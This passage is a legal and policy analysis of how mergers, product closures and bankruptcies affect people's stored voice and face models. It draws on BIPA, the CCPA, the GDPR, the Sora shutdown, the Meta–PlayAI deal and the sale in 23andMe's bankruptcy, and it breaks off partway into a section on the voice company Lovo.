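Compensation still matters, and the difficulty of tracing voice fraud is a good argument for fixed sums, which do not require tracing it. But the fixed payments in Illinois and California go to the person whose data were stolen, and the person who loses the most may be Anna's mother, whose own data were not taken.

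23andMe's American customers had to file their claims by 17 February 2026, so someone whose stolen data a criminal first uses in 2028 will have missed the deadline. A fund that stayed open for ten years would suit this kind of harm better, but someone other than the company would have to hold the money, because the company may not last that long.

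## When the company is sold or the product closes

Customers can lose control of their voice and face models without a breach. Larger firms buy cloning start-ups, and companies close products that cost too much to run. A court supervises the sale when a bankrupt company sells its data, but if the company is solvent, customers have only the consent they gave at sign-up and a few rules on transfers, most of which depend on how lawyers structure the deal.

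### Shares, assets, licences and closures

If a large media company buys Parrotfield's shares, Parrotfield remains the same legal person and still holds the models. Its contracts, privacy promises and customers' consents continue, and no data has to move, so it usually needs no new permission from customers. If the media company later tells Parrotfield to copy the models to the media company's servers, that is a transfer to another company, even within one corporate group, and needs its own legal basis.

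In an asset sale, the buyer chooses which assets to take, such as the software, the brand and the customer accounts. If these include voice or face models, the models pass to a company that the users did not choose.

Some technology companies hire a start-up's staff and license its technology instead of buying the company. In July 2025 Google made a $2.4 billion deal of this kind with Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, according to ETCentric's *Meta Platforms Acquires Real-Time Voice Tech Startup PlayAI*. If Parrotfield licensed only its generator, the customers' models would stay with Parrotfield, though it might have trained the generator on their recordings. Parrotfield would still have to protect 50,000 people's models after its best engineers had left.

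If Parrotfield simply closes, nobody new receives the models, but the reason for storing them is gone.

### The Illinois ban on selling

Illinois has the strictest rules on transfers. Section 15(c) of BIPA (Illinois General Assembly, *Retention; collection; disclosure; destruction*) forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric data. Unlike the rule on disclosure, this one has no exception for consent, so a company could not lawfully sell a user's voiceprint even with the user's signed permission.

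No court appears to have decided whether selling a whole business breaks this ban. Read literally, the ban covers such a sale, because part of the price pays for the models. Parrotfield could answer that the legislature was aiming at a market in biometric data, which is how the Seventh Circuit described section 15(c) in Thornley v. Clearview AI (2021), a face recognition case. It could add that a company handing a running service to a successor is not much like a data broker.

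Parrotfield could also point to section 15(b), which lets a company "purchase" biometric data after informing the person in writing and getting a written release. It would be odd for the act to set conditions for buying if every sale were illegal. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because the act doesn't cover some sellers, such as government agencies, and "purchase" could refer to buying from them.

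If the models are biometric data, a buyer that takes them over must get new releases from Parrotfield's Illinois customers or risk the same fixed damages as after a breach, whatever a court decides about the seller. A share sale avoids this problem until the new parent company copies the models.

### California and the promises a buyer inherits

California's CCPA lets people opt out of the sale of their personal information, but a transfer as part of a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy does not count as a sale if the buyer uses the information consistently with the act. Proteus-Cyber reproduces the wording of this exception. A buyer that wants to use the data in a way that materially conflicts with the promises made at collection must give people prominent notice beforehand, but does not need their consent.

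An amendment in force since January 2025, AB 1824, also makes the buyer honour opt-outs that customers gave the seller. Mayer Brown's *M&A Transactions and AB 1824* (2025) describes a new compliance task for buyers, who need to find out which customers had opted out. If Anna lives in California and told Parrotfield not to sell her data, she still cannot stop her voice model from going to the buyer, but the buyer cannot sell it on. The amendment's text, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers only directions about selling or sharing, so it does not clearly protect a customer who had only told Parrotfield to limit its use of her sensitive information.

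The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1824* (2024) traces the bill partly to Facebook's 2014 purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised its users more privacy than Facebook offered. The purchase also led to the FTC's best-known statement on the subject. In April 2014 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's promises would still apply after the sale, and that the companies would need users' affirmative consent before using existing data in a materially different way. The FTC repeated this in guidance for businesses in 2015.

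The weakness became clear two years after the letter, when WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of some uses. An opt-out is not affirmative consent, but the FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case over the change. In 2023 it did act against Vitagene, a DNA testing company that had rewritten its privacy policy to allow wider sharing of data it already held. That case concerned genetic data, but the same reasoning would apply to voice data, because the offence was breaking a promise and did not depend on the kind of data.

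A buyer inherits only the promises the seller made. If Parrotfield promised never to let advertisers use its customers' avatars, the buyer must keep that promise. Without that promise, the FTC would have much less to enforce.

### Europe and China

The GDPR has no special rule for company sales. German regulators published non-binding guidance on asset deals in September 2024. Regulators outside Germany often follow it, according to Morgan Lewis' *German Data Protection Authorities on Asset Deals* (2024), which translates the main passages. Most of the guidance addresses sole proprietors who sell their businesses, but Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that its principles also apply to corporations.

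Under the guidance, a seller may transfer special categories of customer data only with the customer's informed and explicit consent. Latham & Watkins (2024) lists biometric data among the types of data subject to strict requirements. Parrotfield would reply that its voice embeddings probably fall outside Article 9.

That reply may not help Parrotfield much. The guidance generally requires customers' prior consent to sell a customer database as a separate asset, whatever data it contains, with a narrow exception for postal addresses passed between small businesses. If the buyer instead takes over the customers' contracts, German contract law normally requires each customer to agree to the change of company. Anna would therefore have a say in either case.

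The German regulators also say that bidders generally may not see customers' data during negotiations unless those customers consent. A bidder who wants to judge the quality of Parrotfield's clones should therefore listen to clones of volunteers or staff, not browse customer accounts. The regulators let a buyer take over former customers' data for legally required record-keeping only as the seller's processor, which means the buyer stores the data on the seller's instructions and cannot use it for its own purposes. Tax law may require a company to keep old invoices, but it doesn't require keeping old avatars, so there is little reason to transfer a former customer's model.

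Article 22 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company that needs to transfer personal information because of a merger, division, dissolution or bankruptcy to tell people the recipient's name and contact details. The recipient takes on the original company's duties and must get new consent if it changes the purpose or method of processing. This protects people less than the Illinois rule because they cannot refuse the transfer.

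### What a merger clause covers

Most privacy policies contain a clause that lets the company transfer data when it changes hands. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has a typical one, which covers reorganisation, bankruptcy, "transition of service to another provider" and similar deals. OpenAI may disclose users' personal data to the other side during due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before signing, so the data may be shared even if the deal later falls through. It may then transfer the data to a successor "along with other assets". The policy also covers faces and voices, since it lists "Sora characters", the stored likenesses described below, among the content OpenAI collects. In the clause, OpenAI does not promise to name the successor to users, ask their permission or hold the successor to the same policy.

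It is a real question whether someone who accepts such a clause has agreed to let a stranger run their voice model.

Companies have a decent case that customers consent to a transfer by accepting the terms. Customers generally know that businesses change owners, and the transfer clause warns them in advance. If the buyer runs the same service under the same promises, a customer's model still does what they made it for. Illinois law requires a written release for collection but only that a person "consents" to disclosure, so accepting ordinary terms might be enough for the seller. Asking every customer again can also backfire, since a seller that treats silence as refusal might delete a memorial service's only model of a dead parent's voice.

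However, the identity of the holder matters far more for a voice model than for a billing address. Anna could look up Parrotfield's record before she let it produce speech in her voice, but she could not look up an unknown future buyer that the clause did not name. Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, a person must know at least who controls the data for consent to be informed, and Article 7 requires a written request for consent to be distinguishable from other matters. A sentence deep in a privacy policy gives notice of what a company may do, but it does not request the reader's consent.

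The transfer clause is even weaker when the person depicted is not the customer. An employee may have agreed on camera to have an avatar made, while only the employer negotiated the contract that allows the avatar to be transferred.

The objections seem stronger for anything that can imitate a person, because opting out later cannot undo what a bad owner has done with the model. Legally, the clause hardly matters in California, where the transfer needs no consent anyway. In the EU it would rarely count as valid consent. In Illinois it might cover the seller's disclosure but would probably not satisfy the buyer's duty to obtain a release. A buyer could argue that Anna's original release extended to Parrotfield's "successors", and BIPA does not expressly require the release to name every company. But the act requires written notice of the specific purpose and the length of storage, so a buyer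 with different plans would need a new release.

The memorial problem has a simpler solution than presumed consent. The seller could name the buyer, give people several months to answer, and lock the models of those who don't, so that nobody can generate anything from them. Parrotfield would have to store the locked models itself for a while, because in Illinois a buyer that only stores the data has still obtained it.

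### How many models a buyer would get

The table assumes an asset sale in which a cautious buyer asks every Illinois and EU customer for new consent and half of them give it. It also assumes that the 30,000 customers elsewhere need not give new consent, which will not be true in every country.

| Customers | Number | What the buyer needs | Models transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 4,000 | A written release | 2,000 |
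| EU | 10,000 | The customer's agreement | 5,000 |
| California | 6,000 | Notice, if it materially changes how it uses the data | 6,000 |
| Elsewhere | 30,000 | Usually nothing from the customer | 30,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | | 43,000 |

If the same buyer bought the shares instead, it would control all 50,000 models on the first day without writing to anyone. The strictest rules therefore apply to asset sales, the kind of deal lawyers can most easily avoid. Buyers have good reasons to prefer an asset sale, such as leaving behind claims from a breach, but the need for customers' consent is a reason against it. A law that required notice whenever control of the holder changed, and let the people depicted withdraw their models, would close most of this gap. Buyers would know the likely number of withdrawals before they agreed a price.

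### Meta and PlayAI

Meta bought PlayAI, a voice-cloning start-up, in July 2025. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta confirmed the purchase without giving a price and that PlayAI's 35 employees were moving to Meta. According to Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI*, Meta praised PlayAI's natural voices and "platform for easy voice creation" in a memo and said they suited its work on AI characters and wearable devices. Companies such as Walgreens and Salesforce had used PlayAI for voice agents that answer customers' questions.

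Little is public about what PlayAI told the people whose voices it had cloned. The most specific account is *Affected by Play AI / Play HT's acquisition by Meta*, a marketing page for Murf AI, a competitor trying to win over PlayAI's users. In it, Ramesh says that the service would close completely by 31 December 2025. Citing discussions on Reddit, Ramesh adds that users had already suffered disruption to the programming interface that let other software use PlayAI's voices. Murf AI has an incentive to stress the disruption, but it would gain little from inventing a closing date that customers could check.

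Neither PlayAI nor Meta seems to have said publicly whether PlayAI deleted the cloned voices, returned customers' recordings or passed anything to Meta. Reports also leave unclear whether Meta bought shares or assets. If it bought shares, the company that held the clones stayed the same, and customers might have had no right to be asked. If it bought assets that included the clones of Illinois residents, it may have needed a release from each of them. Meta let the service close, which suggests that it wanted the staff and the technology more than the customers' accounts and had little need for their voices, but nobody outside the two companies can check whether it received them.

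Murf AI offered to replicate the voices of PlayAI's customers on its own system, since the closure meant losing their cloned voices. Customers who had kept good recordings could clone their voices again elsewhere in an afternoon, but this was impossible for anyone who could no longer speak and had relied on PlayAI to store the only copy.

### The closing of Sora

OpenAI closed its Sora app, which held users' likenesses, without selling it. The app, a social network for AI-generated videos, launched in September 2025. Users could put themselves into the videos through a feature first called "cameos" and later "characters". According to OpenAI, a short, one-time video and audio recording verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. Users could keep the likeness to themselves, share it with friends or let anyone on Sora make videos with their face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

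OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) defined likeness as both appearance and voice, so a character falls squarely within the subject of this report. The company promised that users could withdraw access to their character at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included it, even drafts made by other people.

A day later OpenAI announced it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on business products. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the API was due to close on 24 September.

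OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* tells users to export their videos as soon as possible. It promises that OpenAI will "permanently delete any data associated with your use of Sora" after the closure and any final export window. The help page gives no date for this and does not mention characters. When OpenAI published the closing dates, it had not decided whether to offer a final export window, The Decoder reported, so users could not work out when the deletion would start. In late August, four months after the app closed, the page still described the deletion as yet to come. OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then that the deletion is complete.

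OpenAI could have set a date for deletion, as Meta did when it closed Workplace, a messaging service for businesses. Meta allowed nine months for downloading data and set the deletion for 1 June 2026, according to its *Workplace is closing in 2026*. OpenAI's promise was vaguer, even though its product was more sensitive because it was built around copies of people's faces.

Delaying deletion is easy to defend for finished videos, since people need time to download them, but harder to defend for stored likenesses. Nobody needs a working copy of Anna's face and voice to download an existing video. Unless something on the developer side still depended on characters, OpenAI could have deleted the likenesses on the day the app closed and kept the videos for export. BIPA requires companies to destroy biometric data once its purpose is met, and Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have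 unnecessary data erased without undue delay. An Illinois or EU user could argue that the purpose ended on 26 April.

Users who deleted their characters early, such as in March, had a firmer promise. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, the company removes data within 30 days after a user chooses to delete them, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties. Once the app had closed, users could no longer review videos of themselves there, and anyone who wanted a likeness deleted sooner would have had to send OpenAI a privacy request.

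Another exception in the policy lets OpenAI keep content that a user allowed it to train on, once it has "de-identified" the content and separated it from the account. Removing Anna's name can make a typed question anonymous, but people who know her would still recognise her face and voice in a recording. There is no public evidence that OpenAI kept characters on this basis, but the help page does not rule it out. OpenAI also cannot delete the videos of Anna that her friends exported before the deadline.

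The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in autumn 2026 that the company intended to bring Sora back. Keeping the old likenesses would make a relaunch easier, so OpenAI has a motive to delay deleting them, and former users have a reason to ask for confirmation of deletion. The original recording was short, so OpenAI could ask returning users to make a new one.

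## How US bankruptcy law handles customers' data

Suppose Parrotfield files for bankruptcy in the United States. While solvent, it could choose not to sell its customers' voice and face models, but in bankruptcy it answers to its creditors, who will press it to sell anything of value.

### From the filing to the sale

A bankruptcy filing creates an estate, which holds all the company's property for the benefit of its creditors. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code brings property into the estate even where a contract or state law restricts its transfer. Anna could not keep her model out of the estate by citing Parrotfield's terms or the Illinois ban on selling biometric data, though the ban may matter when the estate tries to sell it.

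Managers usually stay in charge in Chapter 11, which is used to reorganise a company or sell it as a business, while a trustee takes over in Chapter 7, which is used to liquidate it. Whoever is in charge has a duty to raise as much money for creditors as they reasonably can. Lenders with collateral collect first, and customers with claims over a breach usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. This is awkward for customers because they may be paid only if their own data is sold.

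The filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company. A customer who is suing Parrotfield under BIPA has to stop and file a claim with the bankruptcy court. Section 362(b)(4) makes an exception for government agencies that enforce laws protecting the public, so a state could still seek an order requiring Parrotfield to secure or delete its models. The state could also ask a court to set a fine, but could not collect it outside the bankruptcy.

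The exception has less effect once the court has approved a Chapter 11 plan, which sets what each group of creditors receives. In July 2026 the judge in 23andMe's bankruptcy, Brian Walsh, ruled that the company's plan barred California from seeking money over the 2023 breach, though the state could pursue other remedies (Stempel, 2026, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*). In October the state settled for $6 million, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*).

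Most estates raise money through a section 363 sale. The company finds an opening bidder, holds an auction and asks the judge to approve the winner. Judges generally defer to a company that has a sound business reason. The sale can be "free and clear" of earlier claims, in which case a buyer of Parrotfield's models would not owe damages for an old breach.

The sale of 23andMe's data does not extinguish customers' own rights. In his June 2025 opinion on the sale, *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, Judge Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri accepted that the company was selling only its own interest in the data, so a Texan who owned a saliva sample before the sale would still own it afterwards.

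Objectors to a sale have to act fast. Walsh noted that in some cases only a few days pass between the announcement of the highest bidder and the start of the hearing. Unless a court pauses the sale during an appeal, section 363(m) generally stops an appeals court from undoing a sale to a good-faith buyer.

### The rule on privacy promises

In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart collapsed and offered its customer list for sale. The list included children's names and birthdays, and the company had promised never to share such information with third parties. The FTC sued, then settled. The settlement let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, to a buyer in a related trade that agreed to keep its privacy promises and to ask customers before changing how it used their data. Many states thought these terms too lax. No suitable buyer appeared, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's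 majority owner, paid $50,000 for the company to destroy the list.

The Toysmart dispute and a similar one over the furniture seller Living.com led Congress to add privacy provisions to its 2005 bankruptcy reform, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The main one is section 363(b)(1), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *11 U.S.C. § 363*. It applies if, on the day of the filing, the company has a privacy policy that prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties. The company may then sell that information in only two situations:

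- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The judge approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. The judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws.

The second route favours the seller, because objectors have to show that the sale is illegal.

The ombudsman is an independent expert. Under 11 U.S.C. § 332 (2020), the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints the ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can report on the privacy policy, what customers stand to lose or gain, and less harmful alternatives, but the judge does not have to follow the advice. An ombudsman appointed only seven days ahead has very little time to find out how an avatar company stores 50,000 people's face models and what it has promised them.

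The 2015 bankruptcy of RadioShack, an electronics chain, showed that the process can work. The company held records on about 117 million customers and had promised not to sell them. After the FTC, the states and others objected, the buyer accepted a much smaller set of data, which included email addresses only if they had been active in the previous two years. RadioShack agreed to destroy the more sensitive records, and customers could opt out. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes the Toysmart conditions as still the template for sales that break a privacy policy.

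### A permissive policy avoids the ombudsman

RadioShack needed an ombudsman because it had made a strict promise about customers' data. Most companies have since adopted merger clauses like OpenAI's, which lets it transfer user data in a bankruptcy. If Parrotfield's policy has such a clause, its lawyers can argue that the policy does not prohibit the sale, so section 363(b)(1) requires no ombudsman. A company with no privacy policy is in the same position.

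The rule also applies only to the policy in force on the day of the filing. A company could loosen its policy the week before, which the law professor Christopher Bradley has called "an invitation for mischief". Walsh agreed with Bradley but chose the simple reading because a judge has to decide quickly whether to bring in an ombudsman and cannot investigate 20 years of website text. He thought the harm would be limited because other laws still apply to the sale and a judge can appoint an ombudsman even when the statute does not require one. The US Trustee has relied on that discretion to request an ombudsman for Character.AI, whose policy allows transfers and changed while the company was looking for a buyer, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

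### Whether a voice model fits the definition

Congress wrote the definition of personally identifiable information with mailing lists in mind. Section 101(41A) first lists a person's name, home address, email address, home telephone number, social security number and credit card number. These count only if the person gave them to the company to get a product or service mainly for personal, family or household use, a limit that JD Supra's *Data Privacy and Bankruptcy* also describes. The definition also covers birth details and any other information about an identified person that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying such individual physically or electronically", but only when these are linked to an item on the first list.

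The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information doesn't mention voices or faces, whereas Section 521.002 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code lists "voice print" as personal identifying information. Anna's voice model would have to qualify under the Bankruptcy Code's final category. It probably does while it is stored in an account with her name and email address, since anyone could identify her by playing its output to people who know her. A seller could object that "will result in" requires more than a possibility, and that a list of 192 numbers identifies nobody until someone runs it through a generator. The definition doesn't mention genetic data either, but Walsh wrote that 23andMe's electronic records "certainly" qualified, and nobody in that case disputed it.

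The definition has two larger gaps. Its limit to household purposes seems to exclude an employee whose employer ordered the avatar, and possibly a self-employed customer who makes advertisements with one. A company could also strip out the names and email addresses and sell the recordings as training data. The recordings would then arguably fall outside the rule because nothing links them to an item on the first list, even though they still sound like the people who made them.

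### Models and datasets as property of the estate

Trained models and datasets can be valuable property. The platform that Character.AI auctioned in December 2026 included its AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer's rights to such assets depend on what the bankrupt company owned, because the estate gets no greater rights than the company had.

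Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, distinguish two common arrangements. A company that has fine-tuned a model licensed from someone else may possess the new weights without being free to transfer them. A company that has only paid for access to another firm's system has little to sell beyond a contract.

If Parrotfield licensed its generator, a buyer with no right to run it could not use the per-person weights from the company's most expensive plan. If Parrotfield sent every request to a cloning service, the service might hold the working clones, and the bankruptcy estate might hold only source recordings and consent clips. A buyer could still make new clones from those recordings with another tool, so a licence that blocks the sale of a model gives the depicted person little protection.

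Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code normally lets a bankrupt company transfer a useful contract even when the contract forbids it. Courts have held that non-exclusive licences of intellectual property can be an exception, so the licensor has to consent. In some regions the company may not even be able to keep the licence without consent. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes how appeals courts differ. The Third and Ninth Circuits, which include Delaware and California, ask whether the law would prevent a hypothetical transfer without consent, even if the company plans none. The First and Fifth Circuits ask whether the company actually intends a transfer. A Delaware bankruptcy could therefore leave Parrotfield unable to run its customers' avatars unless the licensor agreed.

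People who license their likeness might be able to use the same exception. An actress who lets a company use her face has arguably granted a personal, non-exclusive licence, and a court could decide that a buyer needs her consent to take over the licence. Courts do not appear to have ruled on this for AI avatars. The argument is stronger for someone who negotiated a contract than for a subscriber who clicked to accept terms that already allowed a transfer.

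A company can also sell data without selling its business. In November 2026 a New York judge let Google buy data from the defunct Spirit Airlines for $10 million to train AI models. The data included emails, spreadsheets, and booking and frequent-flyer information (Broderick, 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*). The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection after Google agreed to exclude health records, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google also agreed to let an independent assessor review how the data would be de-identified, and promised not to re-identify anyone (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

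These terms suit emails better than voices, because making a voice unrecognisable would ruin the recording for a buyer who wanted that voice.

### How 23andMe sold its customers' DNA data

23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, when it held saliva samples and genetic data from millions of people. Walsh attributes the filing mainly to the cost of legal claims over the company's 2023 data breach. On 31 March the FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2025), wrote to the US Trustee that 23andMe's privacy promises must still apply after a sale, and that any buyer should expressly agree to follow the company's policies and the law. He pointed out that 23andMe had told customers its privacy statement would still apply to their data after a bankruptcy.

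23andMe initially wanted its own adviser, an "independent customer data representative", but in late April it accepted an ombudsman instead (Guerrini and McGuire 2025, *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*).

#### The ombudsman's report

The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June. He thought it highly unlikely that a typical 23andMe customer had understood the clause on selling data. The website's privacy promises were far more visible than that clause, and millions of people had not logged in since the company added the word "bankruptcy" to its privacy statement in June 2022, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*. Richards could not conclude that the sale was consistent with the privacy policies, or that it would comply with state genetic-privacy laws unless customers agreed.

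The consumer privacy ombudsman in 23andMe's bankruptcy mainly advised the company to get separate, affirmative consent from each customer before transferring their data. Failing that, he said, the buyer could take the data but not use any customer's data until that customer agreed. He also suggested a duty to act in customers' best interests, and ways for relatives to delete a dead person's data.

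Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy*, a law firm's commentary, calls the ombudsman's report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It argues that 23andMe's privacy statement might well have covered a sale of the company a year earlier, without an ombudsman, and that bankruptcy does not make the same change of owner more dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the report's reasoning about bankruptcy, but it could equally be a reason to protect customers better in ordinary sales.

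#### The buyer and the price

Seven bidders took part in the May auction of 23andMe, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business, was the backup bidder at $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not raise its bid in a final round on 13 June. The final price was about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers, though it also covered the brand and the rest of the business.

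More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale at first. Most settled or dropped their objections, and only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it. All five have laws requiring consumer genetic-testing companies to get separate express consent before transferring a customer's genetic data to others.

#### Three ways to do the same deal

The contract allowed three structures, which had different consequences for consent.

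| Structure | What happens to the data | Consent under the five states' laws | TTAM's extra privacy promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale of the assets | It moves from 23andMe to TTAM | Most likely required | Apply |
| "Equity Toggle": 23andMe moves the assets to a new subsidiary, then sells the subsidiary | It moves to the subsidiary, which TTAM then owns | Disputed; Walsh held it was not required | Apply |
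| "Plan Toggle": TTAM becomes owner of 23andMe itself through a Chapter 11 plan | It stays where it is | Not required | Do not apply |

23andMe chose the Equity Toggle, under which the new subsidiary would pay for the assets with a promissory note and TTAM would then buy the subsidiary. TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and to let customers delete their data or leave research permanently. It also agreed to follow privacy laws even where its nonprofit status might exempt it, not to share personal information with insurers, and to accept limits on future sales. It promised to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days, provide two years of identity-theft monitoring, and email customers at least two days before closing.

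#### Why the judge approved it

23andMe and TTAM argued that a company whose policy permits a sale can ignore state law, because the requirement to check other laws appears only in the second route of section 363(b)(1). Walsh rejected this argument. He read the section as an additional restriction on companies with strict policies, and saw no sign that Congress had wanted to free other companies from state law. Under 23andMe and TTAM's theory, a bankrupt firm with a loose policy could sell customer records to a convicted identity thief even if a state had banned such sales.

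Walsh then held that the sale complied with the five states' laws. Moving data to a wholly owned subsidiary was a transfer, but the subsidiary was not a "person" or "third party" as those laws intended the terms. Otherwise a testing company would need every customer's consent to reorganise itself or, if the laws were read literally, to give a new employee access. Selling the subsidiary needed no consent because the laws do not regulate who owns a testing company. He limited the exception to transfers that continue or improve the business without harming customers, so moving data to an affiliate that markets drugs would not qualify.

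The states complained that the two-step structure existed to avoid asking for consent. Walsh did not think this argument preposterous, but he found that arguments about form and substance could not settle the dispute. The Plan Toggle counted in favour of approval, and against Richards's advice to require consent anyway, because the company could use it to reach the same result without consent. If he required consent, Walsh expected the company to use the Plan Toggle rather than ask 13 million people. Using it would cost the estate an estimated $20 million or more and would drop TTAM's extra promises.

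Walsh also gave weight to the price, the interests of the breach victims who were the main creditors, and the fact that customers would deal with the same staff under the same policy. About 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts since the filing. He conceded that some people would not be able to leave because they had lost their log-in details, ignored emails or died. He approved the sale on 27 June 2025, and TTAM now owns the data.

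Walsh's reasoning is careful, but the outcome depended heavily on an unusual buyer. Wojcicki had run 23andMe, had over $300 million to spend and accepted limits that a commercial buyer might refuse. Walsh did not rule on the states' objections to a sale to Regeneron.

### From DNA to voices

Walsh's opinion is the most detailed guide to how a court might treat a sale of voice or face models, but it concerns DNA. Voice and face data are similarly sensitive because people cannot replace their voice or face any more than their DNA. DNA reveals facts about relatives, which a voice mostly does not, but the buyer of a voice or face model can do harm by using it, without disclosing anything. The case for consent is therefore at least as strong for Anna's avatar as for her genome.

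The legal protection for genetic data carries over poorly to voices. State genetic-privacy acts generally apply only to companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, according to a document in a U.S. Senate hearing record. No comparable set of state laws requires a cloning company to get separate consent before it transfers a voice. Texas, one of the five states that opposed the 23andMe sale to the end, now exempts most AI developers from its biometric rules. Attorneys general who objected on behalf of Parrotfield's 30,000 customers outside Illinois, California and the EU might have to rely on general consumer law.

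Illinois is the exception, with a stricter rule than any of the five states' laws. Walsh held that state law governs a sale out of the estate, so BIPA's ban on selling biometric data would apply to Parrotfield if its models are biometric. The Equity Toggle would be less help there because the ban applies regardless of who receives the data, so Parrotfield could not rely on the argument that a subsidiary is not a "person". It could still argue that an internal transfer is not a real sale and that a buyer of the subsidiary buys shares, not voiceprints. A Chapter 11 plan might avoid the ban altogether, since Walsh noted that two federal appeals courts have read section 1123(a), which governs the contents of plans, as overriding some other laws.

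Walsh could also assume that 23andMe's business would continue much as before. A failed avatar company may not find a buyer who would continue its business. A buyer who wanted only its recordings, to train a general model, would be in Google's position at Spirit rather than Wojcicki's, and Walsh's exception for transfers that continue the business would not cover the sale.

Parrotfield also could not easily threaten to use a plan instead. If its business sold for $23 a customer, as 23andMe's did, it would fetch about $1.2 million. A small company's plan would cost far less than 23andMe's, but could still use up much of that. A judge who asked for consent would therefore risk Parrotfield ending in Chapter 7 instead, with a trustee selling whatever remained.

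23andMe's customers had some protection because they could delete their accounts before the sale, but this right helps only people who have an account. An employee whose avatar belongs to an employer has no account to delete, and the dead cannot delete theirs. Richards's proposals for dead customers would suit memorial avatar services well. Walsh recommended them to TTAM but did not require them, because there was little evidence about the company's existing practice.

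Publicity may matter as much as any of this. 23andMe had millions of customers, and its bankruptcy drew national press coverage and a hearing in Congress. Walsh mentions only one earlier section 363 sale of genetic data, by the testing company Invitae in 2024, in which nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. A bankrupt avatar firm with 50,000 customers would probably get about as much attention as Invitae did.

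### Insolvency in the UK and the EU

The GDPR and its UK version make no general exception for insolvency, so an administrator who wants to sell a user's voice or face model needs the same legal basis as a solvent company, and the user keeps the right to see and erase their data. Countries differ over who is responsible for the data. In England, the High Court held in 2013 that a liquidator handling a failed company's existing data acts as its agent, so the company remains the controller, the party legally answerable for the data. It took the same view of administrators in 2019, in a case about the group behind Cambridge Analytica. The failed company has little money left to pay a fine, but liquidators and administrators can become controllers of data they use for their own purposes. German law transfers control of the company's assets to the insolvency administrator, who generally becomes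 the controller and so has a much stronger reason to refuse a doubtful sale. In May 2025, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the UK's ICO called for data protections in the US bankruptcy of 23andMe, which also held the DNA of people in their countries.

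## Three AI companies that went bankrupt

Since 2024, three AI companies that stored people's faces, voices or private conversations have filed for bankruptcy in the United States. StoryFile recorded people so that others could question them on video, Lovo sold cloned voices, and Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters. StoryFile and Lovo held material very close to a voice or face model, but they were small companies. Character.AI's case is only an analogy because it mostly concerns chat logs, but it has prompted much more debate about what a buyer may do with users' data.

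### StoryFile

StoryFile, a Los Angeles company, filmed people answering long lists of questions. When someone later asks the recording a question, software plays the best-fitting answer. Its founders had worked on interactive interviews with Holocaust survivors. Mourners at the 2022 funeral of Marina Smith, a founder's mother, could ask her recording questions. StoryFile also sold the service to families.

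The software only replays a person's own words. But the interviews show one person speaking clearly to the camera for longer than cloning companies ask for. Anyone who obtained the archive could make a talking avatar of the people in it, including those who have died.

StoryFile filed for Chapter 11 in May 2024, owing creditors about $4.5 million. That summer, it told the Associated Press that it was reorganising and setting up a fail-safe that would give families access to all their material if the company folded.

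Downloading the interviews is a sensible safeguard for families against loss, but it is less useful against a bad owner, because whoever buys the company also has a copy. The family also gets the clips without the software that matches questions to answers, although other software could now do that job.

The US Trustee objected to StoryFile's sale plan, and a buyer called Key 7 acquired the business in 2025. StoryFile's promise of a fail-safe, made to a news agency, does not bind Key 7 unless the sale contract or the court's order includes it, and it is unclear whether either does. Under the FTC's usual position, Key 7 would at least have to keep the promises in StoryFile's privacy policy, but a policy written for customers may contain little about the people those customers filmed.

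### Lovo

Lovo, based in Berkeley, California, sold software that read text aloud in synthetic voices and let customers clone a voice from a short recording. In May 2024 two voice actors, Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued it in a federal court in New York on behalf of themselves and others in their position.

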